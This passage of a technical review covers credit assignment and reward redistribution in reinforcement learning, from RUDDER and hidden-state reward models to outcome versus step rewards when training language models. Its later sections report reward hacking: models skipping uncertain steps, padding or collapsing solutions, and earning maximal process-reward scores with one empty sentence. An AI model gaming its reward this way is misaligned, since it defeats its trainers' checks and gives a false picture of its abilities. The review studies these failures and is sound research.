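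RUDDER was faster than every method it was compared with on three artificial tasks. In one of them, only the first two of 20 moves matter. Moving up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other opening gives 50. RUDDER's advantage was less clear on 52 Atari games, where it had the higher final score in 29 and the baseline in 23. Tossing a coin for each game would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. The gains were larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that the LSTM has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can create spurious rewards.

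Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, return to the additive model and make it cheaper to fit. Ordinary least squares has to evaluate the network at every step of an episode to use a single label. Their method picks K of the H steps at random and scales up the sum. For a trajectory τ with score F(τ), the loss is

[F(τ) − (H/K) × (sum of predicted rewards at the K chosen steps)]².

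The scaled sum is correct on average, but squaring the error adds a penalty. The expected loss equals the ordinary least-squares loss plus

H² × Var × (1/K) × [1 − (K − 1)/(H − 1)],

where Var is the variance of the predicted rewards within the trajectory. The method therefore favours rewards that are nearly equal across steps. With H = 1,000, the factor multiplying the variance is 1,000,000 for K = 1, about 14,600 for K = 64, and 0 when K includes every step.

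At K = 1, the reward for a state-action pair is the average of F/H over the trajectories that contain it. In the earlier two-step example with totals of 3, 5, 2 and 4, the difference in reward between the first-step actions shrinks from 1 to 0.5, and between the second-step actions from 2 to 1. The ranking of the actions stays the same because every combination appears equally often in the data. In less balanced data, an action can get credit for good actions that usually accompany it.

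Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, using K = 64. It generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER or a uniform split of the return. In most environments it also did better than a version without the penalty, so the bias seems to have helped. However, the final score in these tests was the sum of the benchmark's usual per-step rewards, so the additive assumption was true by construction. The results don't show how the method handles scores that aren't sums of per-step rewards.

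Later methods have changed how the network shares out the return. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measured the correlation between rewards at neighbouring steps and found 0.30 for a walking robot and −0.13 for a lunar lander. Such correlations are a reason to model neighbouring rewards together, but correlated rewards can still add up to the score. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER's differences to segments of a language model's reasoning.

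### Reward models with a hidden state

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the reward model a memory. At each step, an LSTM updates a hidden state h from its previous value and the current state and action. The predicted reward depends on both h and the current step, and the rewards must still add up to the judge's score. The memory plays the same role as the state of a reward machine, but the network learns it from scored trajectories.

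They tested this on five tasks. In four of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and earns rewards inside a treasure zone, and the environment's state shows only its position:

- **Timer:** the treasure gives −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 afterwards.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone moves left and right.
- **Key:** the treasure gives nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
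- **Charger:** the treasure gives more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.

In the fifth task, a lunar lander has to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off again and hover.

An additive model could handle Timer and Moving if its input included the step number, but that would not be enough for Key. Suppose two trajectories reach the same place at the same step, and the agent has the key in only one of them. Each trajectory can then continue in two ways, either spending ten steps in the treasure zone or avoiding it. The trajectory with both the key and the treasure scores 10, and the other three combinations score 0, so the swap test fails.

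On Key, the additive model predicted the score with a mean squared error of 7.76, while three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. In a simpler test, a hidden dial determined how much each value in a sequence counted. The additive model's error was 5.49, and the best model with memory had an error of 0.11. The additive model also failed on a longer version of XOR, in which each press of a switch turned rewards on or off.

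Predicting the score well did not guarantee accurate step rewards. One of the models with memory predicted only the score and, like RUDDER, used the differences between successive predictions as step rewards. It had the lowest score error on Key, but its step-reward error was 0.010, almost the same as the additive model's 0.011. The model that Early and colleagues recommend outputs rewards directly, and its step-reward error was 0.001. This comparison somewhat understates the quality of the rewards obtained from differences, because rewards can be spread differently over the steps and still rank all policies correctly.

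Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and let them see the hidden state. Agents trained with the recommended model came closest to the performance of agents given the true rewards and true hidden state, and outperformed them on Timer and the lunar lander. On the lander task, agents trained with the other two models almost never learned to hover. Agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly because they lacked the memory needed to act on those rewards. The researchers did not train agents on the additive model, so its effect on behaviour was not tested.

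The labels were exact numerical scores from programs, which are much easier to learn from than people's judgements. Early and colleagues also knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers was enough for each task. When they randomly swapped labels between trajectories, at least 30% of labels had to be swapped before the recommended model did as badly as the additive model did with clean labels, except for step rewards on Timer.

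Other methods let the reward depend on the past. *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes the Preference Transformer, which predicts history-dependent rewards and gives more weight to important moments in a clip. *RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that ranks trajectories on history-dependent tasks. The learner then fits a reward to the rankings. By the argument above, this reward needs access to the relevant history, even if the rankings are perfect.

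*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses a transformer, a network that can relate any step to any other. In its experiments, the network does not receive the order of the steps, though the paper suggests adding positions for history-dependent rewards. Without this information, the network could still in principle learn XOR, because the states X and Y show which action belongs where. But it could not distinguish "key, then treasure" from "treasure, then key" if both trajectories contain the same state-action pairs.

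### How people judge clips

Psychologists have found that people rate an experience by giving extra weight to its most intense moment and its last one, rather than by adding up all its moments. This is called the peak-end rule. Suppose a tourist's enjoyment on the three days of a holiday is 5, 9 and 9, and the tourist rates the trip by averaging the best day and the last day, which gives 9. A fourth day at level 3 would raise the total from 23 to 26 but lower the rating to 6. A reward model with memory could learn this rule from ratings. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should aim for the best rating or the best holiday.

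People judging a clip may also consider what lies outside it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, yet most people would probably prefer the first.

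They propose instead that people compare clips by regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best available one. The regret of a step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the negative of its advantage under an optimal policy. A step towards the goal has a regret of 0. A step away has a regret of 2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to return. The clips therefore have regrets of 0 and 4.

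To test this, they taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid and asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which roughly corresponds to giving the observed choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret was the better predictor, but it left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

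Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few preferences, though both models succeeded with enough data. The comparison included a second batch of preferences that Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to help the sum model. Without that batch, the sum model produced policies worse than random ones.

Regret is itself a sum over steps, so a network with one output per step can fit it, and these findings do not show that human judgements break additivity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by summed reward, the network learns the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and the developers mistake it for the reward.

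Jia and colleagues proved that an advantage function is a valid step reward, so the mistake is often harmless. It can even speed up learning, because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the immediate reward shows which action is best. But the learned rewards depend on the environment's transitions, so they may be wrong if the environment changes.

Tasks without a fixed length pose another risk. Adding the same constant to every output doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the data can't determine that constant. In the example, the correct advantages are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. If the network's outputs are all 1.5 too high, these become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping away and back then earns 1, and an undiscounted agent can repeat this forever without reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues reduced the problem,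 but did not eliminate it, by including clips that continue after the end of an episode with a reward of 0.

Another approach is to change how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some people each clip's total reward and others its regret. Both groups' choices moved towards the number they saw. Training people to calculate one of the numbers also moved their choices towards it. When people were trained on one game and tested on another, only the training on totals had a clear effect. Even then, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the trained people's choices fitted totals.

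Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards totals, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. These groups had only nine people each.

Closer agreement with the sum model did not always produce a better reward. People who learned to compare totals followed the model more closely in the game they had trained on, but the rewards learned from their choices there led to worse behaviour than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what comparisons of totals can identify. The 2022 paper illustrates such a limit with a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose, where losing gives a reward of -10 and declining gives 0. A perfectly consistent judge of totals prefers winning to declining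 and declining to losing, whether the reward for winning is 9 or 11. But the agent should decline in the first case and gamble in the second.

*SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model that falls between summed reward and regret. The model includes a version of the Q-function, so the judge can consider where a clip leads. *SP3O* trains a policy without fitting a separate reward model. None of these experiments tests for preferences like XOR, where the value of one step depends on an earlier one. Such a test would require asking people about swapped clips.

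### Giving the network more of the history

A per-step reward model's input can include more than the current state. Including the action taken in X is enough to fit the XOR scores. In many environments, earlier actions leave traces that don't have to be added to the input separately. For example, a camera image may show that a key is missing from its hook, even if the agent's position does not.

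*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft. It is hard to tell from a single frame whether an agent has achieved a goal such as shearing a sheep for wool, so MineCLIP takes as input the last K frames and a description of the goal. Its developers trained it on a large collection of videos with text.

This reply is right about many tasks, but a window of K frames misses anything that happened earlier and left no visible trace. An agent that picked up a key 60 steps ago looks the same in a 16-frame window as one that never had it. A longer window or a learned memory can solve this, but it also allows more possible explanations for each score. With the whole history as input, a network can match every recorded score by assigning all of it to the last step and 0 to every other step. The agent then still gets no feedback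 on how well it did until the episode ends.

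## Rewarding only the final result when training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often know only whether the finished answer is right. The model writes a solution one token at a time, and a checker then scores the whole text. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review, lists programs that compare the final answer with a reference, programs that run the model's code or verify its proof, and language models that act as judges. A process reward model is a judge that scores each step of the reasoning.

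### The text records its own history

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) treats text generation as an environment where the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action appends one token. This environment is tree-shaped, so a per-step reward given at the last token can express any score of the finished text.

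Suppose a designer accepts either of two methods for solving an equation, but wants the model to check its result with the other. As in the XOR task, the right second action depends on the first. This causes no difficulty here because the finished text shows both actions.

### What the text can leave out

This stops working when the model no longer sees the whole text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for identifying which actions caused a result, cites a set-up in which software agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. On tasks that long, a developer may cut the older text or replace it with a summary. If the summary omits which method the model used, two histories that need different checks lead to the same state. No reward based on that state can favour the right check in both cases, and the model can't reliably choose it either. Including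 the method in the summary solves this problem.

Some facts never enter the text. For example, an agent may delete a file without finding out whether a backup exists. The designer could still reward each text with its average score across all the situations consistent with it. This would rank all policies correctly, since the agent can't act on facts it doesn't see, but calculating the average requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Letting the checker inspect the environment is usually easier.

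Hidden facts also make it harder to tell which actions helped. Zhang proves that records of text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to tell even whether an action was better or worse than its alternative. Suppose an agent happened to use command 1 whenever a hidden switch was on and command 2 whenever it was off, and always succeeded. The records fit two explanations. In the first, command 1 always works and command 2 works only with the switch off. In the second, command 2 always works and command 1 works only with the switch on. If the switch is on half the time, using command 1 instead of command 2 raises the success rate by 50 percentage points under the first explanation and lowers it by 50 under the second.

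Scoring each complete text still cannot express a goal about how answers are distributed. If a designer wants a model to pick random digits with equal probability, a score for each answer can at best give all ten digits the same reward. Always picking 7 would then score as well as picking evenly, as with the patrol robot. Standard training already includes a goal of this type, a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour of a reference model. The penalty depends on the model's probabilities, so no fixed score for single texts can replace it.

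### One score for hundreds of tokens

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used way to train on outcome scores. The model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average, and training makes the tokens of attempts with positive credit more likely. This is the policy gradient method with the group average as the subtracted constant.

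Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 2 of 8 attempts are correct. Subtracting the average score, 0.25, gives each correct attempt a credit of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that also divides these credits by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Credit if correct | Credit if wrong | After division, if correct | After division, if wrong |
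|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Mishra and colleagues prove that every token in an attempt gets the same credit. All rewards before the last token are 0 and there is no discounting, so the total reward from any token onwards equals the final score. The credit is this total minus the group average, which is also the same for every token. In a correct attempt of 500 tokens, each token gets 0.75, even those in a calculation that the model got wrong and later corrected. In a failed attempt, even a correct first step gets −0.25.

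*OPPO* (2026) explains that a token's credit should ideally be the change it makes to the expected success rate. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving a problem, a substitution raises this to 90%, and the model goes on to solve the problem. The substitution should get 0.65 and the rest of the solution 0.10, which add up to 0.75. GRPO instead gives 0.75 to every token in both parts.

Much of this error cancels over many attempts. If all eight attempts begin with the same phrase, its credits add up to 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. But the cancellation is noisy, which matters more in long texts. According to Zhang, solutions to easy school problems take about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, averaged about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition.

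The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 92% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it sometimes solves.

### Comparing outcome rewards with step rewards

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome feedback with step feedback on mathematical word problems. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that outcome feedback needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, and that step feedback greatly reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of step labels. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they showed that such labels can improve mathematical reasoning.

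Palandye and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Their step reward was the fraction of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for very long answers. They also tried weighted mixtures of the step and outcome rewards. They measured how often the reasoning was logically well formed on a sample of 45 questions.

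| Reward | Correct answers | Well-formed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% step, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% step, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% step, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Step only | 63.7% | 22% |

The step reward produced the most correct answers. The choice of the 1,319 test questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points, though another training run might give a different gap. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that the step reward also improved the reasoning, but their measurements, made on a small sample, show the opposite. The model trained on the step reward alone had the lowest share of well-formed reasoning, and its solutions differed most in length from the reference solutions.

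Their step reward also averages all the step scores into one number per attempt. Under GRPO, every token in an attempt still gets the same credit, so the gain can't come from crediting the right tokens. It more likely comes from distinguishing between wrong answers. Eight failed attempts all score 0 under the outcome reward, but some contain more correct steps than others. The step reward also uses the reference calculations, which the outcome reward doesn't use.

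Other comparisons differ on how much step rewards help. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight the reward gave to matching a reference line of reasoning. Training with outcome rewards alone lowered performance on abductive problems, which require inferring causes from effects. A weight of 0.2 on the reasoning was enough to restore it.

By contrast, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many step rewards all failed on three model sizes and two datasets. These included scores from a language-model judge, rules for checking intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Even plausible rewards had to differ greatly between linear algebra and logical inference. Step rewards are easier to design when a reference solution lists the expected calculations, as in GSM8K.

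### When the designer doesn't know the best route

An outcome reward lets the model find its own way to the answer. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compared this with training a model to imitate fixed written explanations. Rewarding correct answers gave better results on every held-out task with Qwen3-4B, and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model. The explanations were synthetic, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. The experiment supports letting a model explore, but it does not compare outcome rewards with step rewards.

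Training on outcomes alone can also make a model better at finding errors in individual steps, but a model that gets better at judging final answers may not get better at judging the reasoning behind them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language-model judges using only labels for final answers. One judge, which started out better at checking steps, also improved at finding errors in them. Another, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging answers but later got worse at finding step errors.

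### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Whether a correct answer with faulty reasoning deserves a reward depends on the designer's goal. Rewarding it is not a mistake if the designer wants only correct answers, but *Checking the Checkers* counts the reward as a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge correct solutions by three other language models, and found faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on outcomes, its accuracy rose, but the share of correct solutions with faulty reasoning stayed near 30%.

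They then changed the score so that a sound correct solution earns 1, a flawed correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. The credit a flawed solution gets depends on the rest of the group. If 1 of 8 attempts is sound, 2 are flawed and 5 are wrong, the average is −0.5, so each flawed one gets a credit of 0.5 before division. If 5 are sound, 2 are flawed and 1 is wrong, the average is 0.5 and each flawed one gets −0.5. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions early in training, when most attempts are wrong, and it learns to avoid them later, when most are sound.

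Ding and colleagues compared this score with an ordinary outcome reward on Qwen2.5-32B. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Correct, outcome reward | Correct, with penalty | Flawed share, outcome reward | Flawed share, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
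| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

The same model measured the shares of flawed solutions and supplied the labels for training the flaw detector, so these figures may overstate the method's benefit. In a small human check of 60 correct solutions from each model, people also found fewer flawed solutions with the penalty (9) than without it (15).

The penalty applies to the whole attempt, so a designer who cares about the reasoning doesn't necessarily need a reward for each step. The designer can score the finished text on whether it reaches a correct answer by sound steps, but it is difficult to build a checker that can recognise sound steps.

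Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because a guess is often right. The medical model in *Gazal-R1* (2025), which was trained on such questions, could learn to pick the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. A doctor who relies on the explanation could be misled even when the answer is right.

Outcome checkers also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which code earned a reward but failed a further check. About 48% of the programs were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). In the other cases, the further check could be at fault, for example because one of its tests was defective.

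### How models exploit step rewards

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for when maximising step rewards still leads to the best outcome. At every point, all the actions that lead to the highest total step reward must also be among the best for the outcome. A tie for the highest total can violate this condition, since the model may choose the tied action that is worse for the outcome.

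Many natural step rewards fail this test. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding the fraction of steps that came before the first error. Suppose a solution has four easy steps and a final hard one that the model gets right 60% of the time. If the model attempts all five, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 on average. If it leaves out the hard step, it earns 1, unless the judge counts the gap as an error. In their experiment, the model learned to skip steps it was unsure of. Its accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

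*ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar behaviour with a language model as the judge. When the reward combined the average step score with a verdict on the whole solution, the model being trained padded its solutions with extra steps. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the model wrote its whole solution as a single step. Models also exploited the judge when it rewarded only the outcome, so part of the problem is the learned judge.

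In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems using only the scores of process reward models. With one of these reward models, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out why, they reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

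The other process reward model scored each solution by its lowest step score. The trained model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistakes, so it earned the maximum reward, and accuracy fell to zero. The problems may have been too hard for such a small model, and Tiwari and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with outcome rewards. The experiment shows that useless solutions can earn high step rewards, but not that outcome rewards would have produced better solutions.

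Adding up step scores can produce the wrong objective even when each score is accurate. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) considers a 100-step argument in which each step has an independent 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but the whole argument is correct only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). In a test on 50 solutions to GSM8K problems, 8 had at least 80% of their steps marked correct but ended in a wrong answer. Six of those had every step marked correct, because the automatic scorer checked the arithmetic and missed errors in setting up the problem or extracting the answer. These six are better evidence of a weak scorer than of a problem with adding up scores.

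### How far apart the checks can be

A designer can check a long argument at intervals instead of checking every step or only the result. Emadi calculates how far apart the checks can be while still showing whether any given step was good.

The calculation treats an argument as a chain of states, such as "sound so far" and "unsound". Later steps can spoil a good start or repair a bad one, so the final result says less and less about earlier steps. Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive each later step. If each later step has a 5% chance of turning sound into unsound or the reverse, η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. With n recorded outcomes, and an initial difference of Δ² between the states after a good and a bad step, one can judge a step reliably only if its distance from the result is at most about

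ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η).

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this is about 109 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. More data helps little, since doubling n at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

A check partway through shortens the distance. If η is the same at every step, even spacing is best, because the step at the start of the longest gap is the hardest to judge. For a 100-step chain with η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, judging the earliest steps from the final result alone takes on the order of 3 × 10¹⁶ outcomes. Three evenly spaced checks reduce the longest gap to 25 steps and the number of outcomes needed to about 75,000. If some steps blur the difference more than others, the checks should be closer together around those steps.

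Emadi tested the distance formula and the spacing rule only on artificial chains with known η. Nobody can yet use them to say how many tokens a particular language model can write between checks. The calculation also treats each step separately, although a model that learns to recognise a type of error near the end of some solutions may be able to spot it near the beginning of others.

In another experiment, Emadi found that 16 attempts at the same GSM8K problem were worth only about 2.2 independent ones, because their results were correlated. The correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others, since attempts sampled independently from one prompt are uncorrelated once the problem is fixed. If so, extra attempts would still help to measure the success rate on that problem.

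A step that is hard to judge from the final result may also have little effect on that result. In the example with η = 0.81, whether the argument is sound at a given step changes the chance that it is sound 50 steps later by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percentage point. Ignoring an error at that step therefore does little harm if only the result matters, but a designer who needs every step to be valid has to check for it.

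When later steps can't repair a mistake, however, outcomes initially provide almost no information about an early step, as in the all-success task. That step will matter a great deal once the model has learned to do the later ones reliably, and checks along the way can reveal its importance much sooner.
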